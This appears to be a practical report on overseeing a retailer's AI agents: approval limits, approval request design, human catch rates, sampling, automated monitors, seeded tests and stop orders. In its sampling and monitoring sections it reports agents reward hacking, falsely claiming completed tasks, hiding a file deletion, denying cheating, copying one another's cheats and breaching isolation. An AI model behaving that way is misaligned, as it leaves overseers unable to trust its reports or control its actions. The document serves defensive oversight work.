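The error rate is the share of proposed actions that are wrong, and the catch rate is the chance that the reviewer notices a wrong one. Suppose 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, a wrong refund loses the full amount, the manager catches 75% of the wrong ones, and each review costs 3 euros in staff time and delay. Out of 1,000 refunds, 20 are wrong and the manager stops 15. The reviews cost 3,000 euros, so they save money only if each of those 15 refunds would have lost more than 200 euros. The retailer's limit is therefore 3 / (0.02 × 0.75) = 200 euros.

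| Change | New limit |
|---|---|
| The error rate rises to 4% | 100 euros |
| The error rate falls to 0.5% | 800 euros |
| The manager catches only 25% of errors | 600 euros |
| A review costs 6 euros | 400 euros |
| The retailer recovers half of each wrong refund | 400 euros |

The retailer should treat the figure as a rough estimate. A check of 200 past refunds would find about four errors, and with so few, the true error rate could easily be 1% or 4%. The limit could then be anywhere from 100 to 400 euros.

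An average error rate can also hide large differences. If 10% of courier claims are wrong, the limit for those should be 40 euros, even if 200 euros is right for customers' refunds.

Reviewers also refuse some correct refunds. If the manager refuses 2% of them and each refusal costs 10 euros in complaints, the full cost of a review is about 3.20 euros and the limit rises to 213 euros.

In the row on catch rates, a worse reviewer gets fewer cases to review. This makes financial sense because a review that catches little isn't worth much, but the retailer would do better to find out why the manager misses so many errors. The catch rate also depends on the limit. A lower limit means more requests, and people pay less attention to each one, so the retailer should measure the catch rate again after any change to the limit.

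### Harms the formula leaves out

If an agent emails one customer's address to another, it may seriously harm the first customer without any loss to the retailer. The formula can include other people's losses, but some of them can't sensibly be measured in money.

Average loss is also a poor guide to disasters. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing 20 million euros averages out to 2 euros, which is less than a review costs. But a company that wouldn't survive the loss should still review the action.

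The formula doesn't account for deliberate fraud, and a dishonest claimant who discovers the limit will ask for 199 euros. The retailer can make this riskier by holding a small random share of payments below the limit for approval. Where the law requires human oversight, as it will for high-risk systems in the EU, a company can't skip it even if the formula doesn't justify it.

The retailer therefore needs a short list of actions that always require approval, whatever the formula's result. The list would include closing an account, sending customer data outside the company and changing an agent's limits.

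### One limit for the whole claim

The formula gives 0.02 × 0.75 × 180 = 2.70 euros for each 180-euro payment on the courier's claim, which is less than the 3-euro cost of a review. The retailer would therefore skip the review all five times and lose 900 euros. For the whole 900-euro claim, the formula gives 13.50 euros, so a review is clearly worth its cost. The whole claim is the right unit because if it was false, all five payments were losses.

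The retailer's inventory caps the total for each claim, which solves this for a single agent. If the retailer adds an agent that issues vouchers, the refund agent could pay 180 euros on a claim and the voucher agent could add 150, each within its own limit. Both agents' tools should check one shared total that neither agent can edit.

The tools should also reserve the amount before paying. Otherwise two agents could read "0 euros paid" in the same second and each pay 180. If a payment times out, its amount should stay reserved until someone confirms that no money moved.

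The limit should apply to the amount requested as well as the amount paid. If the harness counts only payments, the refund agent sends the first 180 euros of a 900-euro request before anyone sees the request. Anthropic's automated check avoids a similar problem by treating a chain of commands as one action.

A claimant could still submit five claims of 180 euros under five numbers. A second limit, on the total each recipient gets in a day, would catch that. This limit has to allow for an honest courier with 20 real claims, so the retailer should base it on the courier's usual daily total.

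### What an approval request should contain

Uninformative approval requests can lead users to allow harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

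A good request for the courier's claim could look like this:

| Part | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay 900 euros to the courier's account on claim C-7731; nothing paid so far |
| Origin | The courier's claims agent asked the refund agent; no person at the courier is named |
| Independent evidence | The order, its value and the customer's confirmation of delivery |
| What can't be undone | The retailer can ask for the money back but can't reclaim it |
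| Choices | Approve once, refuse this payment, refuse the whole claim, or ask for more evidence |
| Deadline | Expires unpaid after 48 hours |

The origin of a task should be taken from the audit trail, because the last agent in a chain may not know it. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic's software therefore checks the task when one agent hands it to another.

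The evidence must come from somewhere other than the agent. *CURA* (2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer and found that it ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming the task was complete. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its automated check reads, so that the agent's arguments can't sway the result. A manager can read the agent's summary, but preferably after looking at the evidence. The courier's photograph isn't independent evidence either, since the courier is asking for money.

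*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission systems separate rejecting one action from rejecting an entire approach. Following this recommendation, the manager can refuse either the payment or the whole claim. If the manager could refuse only the 900-euro payment, the agent might try five smaller ones.

The approval then has to apply to what the manager saw and nothing else:

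1. The harness computes a hash of the tool, amount, recipient, claim number and requesting agent.
2. The approval system shows the manager those values, then signs the hash with the manager's identity and an expiry time.
3. Just before paying, the payment tool recomputes the hash from the actual call and refuses to pay if it differs.
4. The tool checks the claim's total again, in case another agent has paid in the meantime, and marks the approval as used.

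For a software change, the hash must cover the contents of any script as well as the command that runs it. Each approval should be valid only once, because software can easily apply it to actions the human didn't approve. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where its check wrongly allowed an action, the check had detected the danger but treated an earlier approval or a vague instruction as covering the action.

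### Absent approvers and second organisations

If nobody answers an approval request, the payment should not go out. If silence counted as consent, false claims would be easiest to get paid while the manager was on holiday. When Anthropic's coding agent runs without a screen on which to ask the user, the process ends after its actions are repeatedly blocked. Yan's prototype asks the user whenever a rule is missing or the action classifier fails or has low confidence. The log should record "expired" separately from "refused", because an expired request doesn't show whether the claim was valid.

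Sometimes waiting for approval does harm. If the refund agent suspects that someone has taken over a customer's account, it could pause the order without approval, since staff can easily undo the pause, but ask before closing the account.

A named deputy should receive the request after a few hours. The deputy needs the same authority as the manager and must be a person with no interest in the payment. If requests often expire, the limit is too low or the team is too small.

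When a chain of agents spans two organisations, an approval request passed back up the chain through the A2A protocol can reach the wrong person. In the courier's case, the refund agent would pass the request up to the claims agent, and a courier employee could end up approving the courier's own claim. The retailer has to send payment approval requests to its own manager, outside that chain.

Each company should approve only what it is responsible for. A named employee at the courier first confirms that the claim is genuine. The retailer's manager then sees that confirmation and decides whether to pay. Both approvals cover the same claim number and amount, and both lapse if the courier later changes the amount.

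### How well people catch errors

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. A manager who pays a false claim because the agent recommended it makes an error of commission.

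Wrong suggestions from an AI system can sharply reduce human reviewers' accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the figures don't measure how any real product performs.

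For AI agents, three studies from 2026 measured how often people caught something wrong.

Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who decided on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. Some of these approvals may have been sincere, since 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but about a third also let the agent read private messages. Another group of 35 set rules in advance and did worse. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

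In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes that the visible checks didn't catch. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure seemed to sharpen their attention only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden mistakes in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did a task correctly in between.

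The largest test, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), covered 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment set up for the study. Midway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Putting these catch rates into the retailer's formula, with the other figures unchanged, shows how much depends on them:

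| Study | Errors caught | Break-even limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, people who decided on every action | 60% | 252 euros |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% | 380 euros |
| Anthropic, all testers | 14% | 1,103 euros |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3,000 euros |

None of these people were checking refunds or had their own money or job at stake, so the retailer shouldn't copy the figures. Some evidence suggests that professionals do better at their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing familiar tasks. Three of the nine had similar conditions, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists overseeing a language model noticed most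 of its invented findings. The mammography result suggests that expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

Data from everyday use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% it reported earlier. A high approval rate does not by itself show careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if only 2% were wrong. People's accounts of their own habits are more worrying. Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about permissions, and of the 107 who answered, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

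### Does approval become a formality?

Markus Nispel, a technology chief at the network company Extreme Networks, argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approval can turn into a ritual as systems prove reliable and alerts multiply. He argues that reviewing every action puts a name beside a decision nobody really made, without creating accountability. He recommends that people judge outcomes and check that the agent stayed within its limits.

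The evidence for this is more convincing for frequent, routine prompts than for rare, important ones. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Users may reject a plan just to adjust it, so the gap could overstate how much more carefully they review plans, but it suggests that people engage when a request is worth reading.

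Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, also describe users clicking through dozens of prompts. They found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. They still want to keep people involved. They argue that an instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user would accept, and that no model can supply information the user never gave. Their argument is strong for decisions that depend on what someone wants, but it gives little reason to ask about every command.

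The retailer could send the manager fewer requests by asking for one approval per claim instead of one per payment. For the largest claims, the manager could look at the evidence and write down an amount before seeing the agent's proposal. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Adding the agent's explanation is less promising. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

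An agent needs fewer human approvals if it runs in a sandbox where it can't reach anything valuable. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing its coding agent cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Refund payments have to leave the sandbox, but the retailer could limit losses by giving the refund agent an account that holds only one day's expected refunds.

**Automated decisions.** In a test by Anthropic, which sells the product, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers approved most of them. In August 2026 the company began making this check the default for new sessions on several plans. However, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

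A check like this could handle most refunds. If it removed 89% of the errors first, the error rate would fall from 2% to 0.22% and the limit for human approval would rise to about 1,800 euros. That assumes the manager would still catch 75% of the remaining errors. This is optimistic because the errors that get past software may also be the hardest for a person to see.

**Time and authority to refuse.** A manager who spends two minutes on each request can decide at most 30 an hour, with no time for other work. Refusing a request also has to be as easy as approving it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people check figures that they believed an AI system had extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall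 accuracy didn't suffer. A small bonus for accuracy had no clear effect, while people sceptical of AI caught more errors.

If the retailer's form requires a written reason for refusing, it should also require one for approving. A manager whose targets suffer whenever a refund is delayed doesn't really have the authority to refuse.

The retailer can test all this the way Anthropic did, by occasionally adding a false claim to the real requests and blocking the payment even if the manager approves it. If managers catch only 30% of the false claims, the break-even limit is 500 euros instead of 200 euros.

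## Reviewing the work of many agents with few people

With a 200-euro limit, most refunds go out without approval, so people have to check them afterwards. Suppose the retailer has three reviewers, one of them an engineer who also approves the coding agent's changes. If each reviews for six hours a day and spends five minutes on each case, together they can handle 216 cases a day.

Reviewers have to use 100 of their 216 checks on the 60 refunds above the limit and the 40 code changes, which leaves 116 checks for the other 1,140 refunds. The table shows what happens if volume doubles and the number of staff doesn't.

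| | Today | Double the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the reviewers can handle | 216 | 216 |
| Large refunds and code changes | 100 | 200 |
| Checks left over | 116 | 16 |
| Other refunds | 1,140 | 2,280 |
| Share of those checked | 10% | 0.7% |
| Chance of sampling a wrong one, if 1% are wrong | About 70% | About 15% |

For the last row, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a correct refund, so the chance that all 116 do is 0.99^116, or about 31%.

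If volume doubled, reviewers would have only a seventh as many spare checks, because they review large refunds and code changes first. At 2.16 times today's volume, they would have none. A fourth reviewer could check 72 more cases a day, which at double the volume would raise the chance of sampling a wrong refund from 15% to about 59%.

Even today, the reviewers miss most individual errors. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the agent makes about 11 wrong refunds a day, and the sample contains about one of them. The sample is mainly useful for estimating the error rate.

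### Random, risk-based and stratified samples

In a random sample, software gives each refund the same chance of being picked, which gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. But small, risky groups get few checks. If couriers send 20 claims a day within the limit, a 10% sample includes only about two.

In a risk-based sample, reviewers check refunds with warning signs, such as a new recipient, an unclear photograph or a retry after a refusal. They find more errors per hour this way, but only the kinds that someone anticipated, and they learn little about the refunds they skipped.

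A stratified sample divides the refunds into groups and draws a random sample from each. The retailer could check all 20 courier claims and 96 of the other 1,120 refunds. If the reviewers found two wrong courier claims and one error among the other 96 refunds, that one error would represent about 12 among the 1,120. Adding the two wrong courier claims gives an overall rate of about 14 in 1,140, or 1.2%. Dividing the three errors by the 116 checks would give 2.6%, which is too high because it gives the courier claims too much weight.

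The retailer could also mix the methods and check all 20 courier claims, 46 refunds with warning signs and 50 drawn at random from the rest. It should keep the random 50 even when time is short and they turn up little, because checking them offers the best chance of finding a problem nobody thought to look for.

### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen refunds and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, they would find no errors in 300 checks only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, provided they are all clean, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks.

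A rate just under 1% would still mean about 4,000 wrong refunds a year. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70%, the same clean sample puts the rate below about 1.4%. The result applies only to the period the sample came from. The retailer could collect its sample of 300 within three days at 116 random checks a day, but it would need 19 days at 16 a day, and by then the vendor might have updated the model.

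The rate of cheating found in an audit of AI agents can depend on the audit's method. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) notes that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Kouremetis's team audited 1,518 runs individually and found that, among runs with no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved it. The figures aren't directly comparable because the audits covered different models, and one counted all logs while the other counted only passes. But NIST warned that its AI review tool could have missed cases, even though people confirmed each reported case.

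### Different sampling rates for different agents

Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it measures how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

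| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs to check for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

The last column follows from the rates by the same arithmetic as before. Sampling is pointless for an agent like the one in the bottom row, so the retailer should either require approval for each of its actions or replace it.

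These figures are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. None of the published figures measure refunds, so the retailer should use them only to set its first sampling rates and then rely on its own results. Two Google models scored 8.0% and 62.8%, and a gap that large is a good reason to start afresh after every model update.

Suppose two agents share the small refunds equally, and earlier samples suggest that 1% of the first agent's refunds are wrong and 9% of the second's. The retailer could split its 116 checks in several ways:

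| Checks on the first and second agent | Wrong refunds sampled per day |
|---|---|
| 58 and 58 | 5.8 |
| 30 and 86 | 8.0 |
| 0 and 116 | 10.4 |

The last split finds the most errors but would never show that the first agent had got worse. The middle one gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. It follows a standard rule, setting each agent's checks in proportion to its number of refunds multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate. The retailer should also weigh the possible harm, because an agent that rarely errs but can close accounts may need more checks than one that errs often but only drafts emails.

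Asking agents about their work can't replace checking it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Most evaluations measure agents working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test what happens when agents can see one another's work. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

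| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record of teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

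The results depend heavily on the model, and about 80% of the agents used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments the researchers planted the first cheat.

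Agents outside the laboratory have also picked up bad behaviour from one another, but the cause is harder to establish. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it's unclear how much the messages changed their behaviour. Vaid's experiments avoid that problem because the researchers chose which agents saw a cheat and how it was labelled in the record.

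Suppose each run of the refund agent starts with a list of similar past claims and how the retailer settled them. The courier's claim would appear as 900 euros, paid in five parts, and later runs might treat that as the accepted way to handle a large claim. At the rates in Vaid's experiments, the number of cheating agents in a team of 20 would rise from about one to about 19 after a single accepted example. The retailer's exact numbers would probably differ, but an error rate measured on separate agents would probably be a poor guide to the error rate of a group that shares a record.

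When reviewers find a wrong refund, they also need to correct any shared record quickly. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when the record added that auditors had since overturned the decision. In another, after an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. The retailer should therefore add a claim to the list only after matching it with the payment records. Vaid didn't test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops other agents from copying it.

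### Warning signs across the group

Anthropic warns that quirks that are harmless in a single agent might add up to unwanted results across a group. A reviewer who reads one refund at a time could easily miss this, so the retailer also needs to watch figures for the whole group.

| Warning sign | Where it comes from | What the retailer could count |
|---|---|---|
| The same unusual step in many runs | Vaid's networks | Claims paid in several parts |
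| A sudden rise in success | Google DeepMind's agents, described below | A sharp fall in refused claims |
| Contact between agents that should work separately | The Hugging Face attack | Messages over routes missing from the inventory |
| Fewer reports of problems | Honest agents reported the faulty test | Cases that agents refer to a person |
| Large combined totals | The 900-euro loss | Payments per claim, recipient and day, across all agents |

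The DeepMind example comes from The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents were trying to prove mathematical statements, and the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems, which should have made anyone watching the totals suspicious.

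The retailer can set alarms from past data. If it normally splits about two claims a day into several payments, and those claims are unrelated, an alarm set at seven such claims in a day would go off by chance less than twice a year on average. The alarm shows reviewers where to look next, but they still have to find out whether the cause is a spreading error or something innocent, such as a new rule on instalments.

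Long runs need a similar approach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks after failures that the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI then began monitoring whole runs as well as single actions. The question for these reviews is "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" For the courier's claim, the answer would have been an unapproved payment of 900 euros.

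### What automated reviewers add

Three people can't read every refund, but an AI model can. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes AI companies using separate models, called monitors, to read transcripts of finished work and flag anything suspicious. People then judge the flagged cases and decide how to respond.

If few refunds are wrong, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Of the 1,140 small refunds, about 11 are wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of wrong refunds and flags 5% of correct ones would flag about ten of those 11, along with about 56 correct refunds.

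| Refunds that are wrong | Correct refunds flagged | Total flags per day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 67 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 58 | 2% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 16 | 65% |

The monitor in the first row is still well worth having. Its 67 flags fit within the 116 spare checks, and with it reviewers find ten wrong refunds a day instead of one. If the volume doubled, reviewers would have 133 flags to check and time for only 16. In the second row, they would dismiss 57 flags for each real error and might start dismissing every flag.

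Reducing false alarms can take some tuning. In Vaid's first experiment, 22% of the software's flags were wrong. After a revision, the share fell below 1% in the next six experiments. The task was narrow, cheating was clearly defined, and other AI models did the checking, so a retailer with messier cases should expect slower progress.

The AI laboratories have tried this on a far larger scale. rud.is (2026) lists the monitoring rates in Anthropic's August risk report. One monitor covers all output with extended reasoning from common agent harnesses. Another covers 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding harnesses, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools and 0.02% of the rest. A second stage removes false alarms, and about 50 runs a week reach a person. The sampling is stratified, with the highest rates where an agent could do the most harm.

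The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that, in a separate search, a first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look. The retailer's three reviewers would need about 117 years to read that many. Anthropic used its own models for much of the work.

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported. That's encouraging, but we can't learn much from it about how well the monitor finds problems that people miss, because employees only report what they notice.

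Automated review can also be expensive and unreliable. When three METR investigators studied the Hugging Face attack, they had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine. They used about $400,000 in computing credits and had to leave much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

### Errors that agents and monitors share

Two checks are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. If the refund agent misjudges 10% of damaged parcels and the monitor independently misses 10% of those mistakes, only 1% of the parcels end up with an uncaught mistake. But if the same misleading photographs cause both models to err, that figure could be close to 10%.

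A monitor that uses the same model as the agents is more likely to repeat their mistakes, but it can still be useful. In Vaid's experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer and the agents used the same model, and the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. It had a clear rule to apply and could see the code. Sharing a model is riskier when the task is to decide whether a photograph shows a cracked kettle, because a model that misreads the image once may well misread it again.

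The retailer could choose a monitor from another vendor and give it evidence the refund agent didn't produce, such as the payment service's records and the customer's confirmation of delivery. People should also keep reading some of the cases that the monitor passed. Vaid's team had a random 10% of unflagged work reviewed, although the reviewers were also AI models.

Measuring a good monitor's misses this way takes a long time. The monitor in the first row of the table misses about one wrong refund a day among 1,073 unflagged refunds. At 50 random checks a day, reviewers would need about eight weeks for a 95% chance of sampling even one missed refund.

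### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The retailer can test its reviewers by planting false cases, called seeded errors, among the real ones, just as it tests the managers who approve payments. Airports test their screeners in the same way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Because the retailer knows the right answers to the seeded cases, it can learn more about missed errors from a few dozen of them than from thousands of ordinary checks.

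If the retailer adds 40 false refunds over a month and the reviewers catch 28, their measured catch rate is 70%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 55% to 82%. The retailer can then use the measured rate to correct its other figures. For example, if the same reviewers found seven errors in 1,000 real refunds, there were probably closer to ten.

People tend to miss rare faults. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Similarly, when Anthropic planted dangerous commands, testers refused them less often as the session went on. The retailer's reviewers work under similar conditions to those in Wolfe's experiment, since about 99 in 100 refunds they open are fine. Seeds may improve their attention by making errors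 more common, in which case the measured catch rate will be slightly too high.

Seeds can also help decide how long a review should take. At two minutes a case instead of five, the three reviewers could handle 540 cases and check 440 small refunds instead of 116. They would find more errors in total unless their catch rate fell to about a quarter of its five-minute level. Large refunds should still get five minutes because each miss costs more. Spending five minutes on each of the 100 compulsory cases and two on each of the rest would still allow 290 checks of small refunds.

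A few rules keep the tests fair and useful:

- Someone outside the review team keeps the list of seeds and removes them before calculating error rates.
- Staff know that the tests exist, and managers use the results to improve the process, not to rank people.
- The seeds include copies of past mistakes, such as the courier's claim with the names and amounts changed.

Without the last rule, people seed only the errors they can imagine. After OpenAI paused its long-running model, it similarly built new tests from the failures it had observed.

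The monitor also needs seeded test messages, preferably every day. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled both the filter's blocking and its logging, so flagged chats never reached a reviewer. A lack of alerts looks the same whether a filter is working or switched off. A harmless daily test message would probably have exposed the fault within a day. When Anthropic later had a model search the chats, it marked 1,197 as high risk, and 757 of those came from the company's own teams. A list of known tests makes such results much quicker to sort.

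### What can grow with the number of agents

| Task | Work when the number of refunds doubles |
|---|---|
| Approving every large refund | Doubles |
| Finding each wrong small refund by hand | Doubles |
| Investigating the monitor's flags | Doubles, unless false alarms become rarer |
| Enforcing limits on claims and recipients in software | Hardly changes |
| Estimating one agent's error rate from a random sample | Stays the same |

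As the last row shows, 300 clean checks put the rate below about 1% whether the agent made 3,000 refunds or 3 million. Ten copies of one agent can share a sample of 300 if they have the same model, instructions and tools, but ten different agents need 300 checks each, or 3,000 in total. Standardising agents therefore greatly reduces the amount of review, but it also means a single flaw can affect all of them at once.

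The number of possible contacts between agents grows fastest. Four agents can form six pairs, eight can form 28 and 256 can form 32,640. The retailer can slow this growth by allowing only the connections listed in its inventory, which makes the group easier to watch but doesn't make it safe. Each agent in Vaid's networks saw only six others, which limited the links to 768, but cheating still spread through some of the networks.

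Reviewers can judge only so many cases a day, so as the number of refunds grows, the retailer must hire more reviewers or send them fewer cases. It can calculate in advance when they will have too many. If the reviewers must keep doing 50 random checks a day, they have time for 166 large refunds and code changes, which is enough for about 2,000 total refunds a day at today's proportions. A fourth reviewer would raise that to about 2,850. Until that person starts, the retailer should hold any refunds beyond the 2,000th until the next day.

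## Stopping agents and undoing their actions

When a reviewer or a monitor finds a serious error, someone has to stop the agent from repeating it and then repair the damage. Most faults involve one claim or one tool, so switching everything off is rarely the best first step. The retailer can plan six responses in advance. The target times here are invented.

| Response | Effect on the refund agent | Who may order it | Target time |
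|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce autonomy | Every refund needs a manager's approval | The agent's owner or a reviewer | 1 minute |
| Block one tool | It can look up orders but can't pay | The monitor or any reviewer | 1 second if automatic |
| Pause a task | Claim C-7731 waits while others continue | The monitor or any reviewer | 1 second if automatic |
| Revoke credentials | The payment service rejects its account | The manager on duty or security staff | 1 minute |
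| Shut down the agent | It stops, along with its sub-agents | The manager on duty | 5 minutes |
| Shut down the group | All three of the retailer's agents stop | The most senior manager on call | 5 minutes |

The response should match the fault. If the agent misjudges photographs, requiring approval for every refund may be enough. If someone has copied the agent's key, the retailer has to revoke it, because the thief doesn't go through the harness, where approval is required.

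Anyone listed in the table may order their response without asking first, but only the agent's owner may restart it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop agents, withdraw tool access and roll back actions. Without that authority, reviewers can approve actions but can't really intervene.

The monitor needs its own authority to pause agents because people react too slowly. On the courier's claim, the total passed 200 euros at 10:02:34, and the last payment went out nine seconds later. An automatic pause within three seconds would have prevented the last three payments and saved 540 euros, while a manager who took a minute would have been too late to stop any of them. Agents can delete files even faster. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted about 466 files a second.

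### Following a stop order through the chain

Suppose the manager on duty shuts down the refund agent at 14:00, while one payment is under way, a sub-agent is examining a photograph, and ten refunds are queued. At the refund agent's request, the courier's claims agent is also arranging to collect a broken kettle.

1. The harness stops calling the model, but the payment under way may still go through. The payment tool should check for a stop order just before money moves.
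2. The sub-agent keeps working because it runs separately. Every agent should check a shared stop signal before each action, and each sub-agent should have a time limit in case the signal fails.
3. The agent's token stays valid until it expires. Short-lived tokens reduce this problem.
4. A separate program picks up the ten queued refunds and may restart any that fail. The retailer needs a register of running tasks, including queued jobs, so that staff can find and cancel them.
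5. The courier's agent carries on, because the retailer has no control over it. Only the contract can require the courier to stop it.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks for the first problem, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework reported that the run was over, usually because the tool was running in a separate thread.

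Pausing for approval has a similar weakness. Five of the frameworks offer it, but if a model requests two actions at once, the pause may hold one while the other goes ahead. In 1,200 runs with four older models, on tasks chosen to provoke this fault, 215 actions took effect during the pause. On an independent benchmark, the models mostly made changes one at a time, so the fault may be rare in everyday work. A gate outside the framework blocked all the actions that the pause missed and added about a millisecond to each change. The retailer should therefore put its final check in the payment tool.

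Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why a confirmed cancellation or a revoked token doesn't prove that an agent's actions have stopped. The confirmation shows only that the agent received the request, and the revocation shows only that nobody should be able to use that token again. A refund that a queue has already accepted could still go through.

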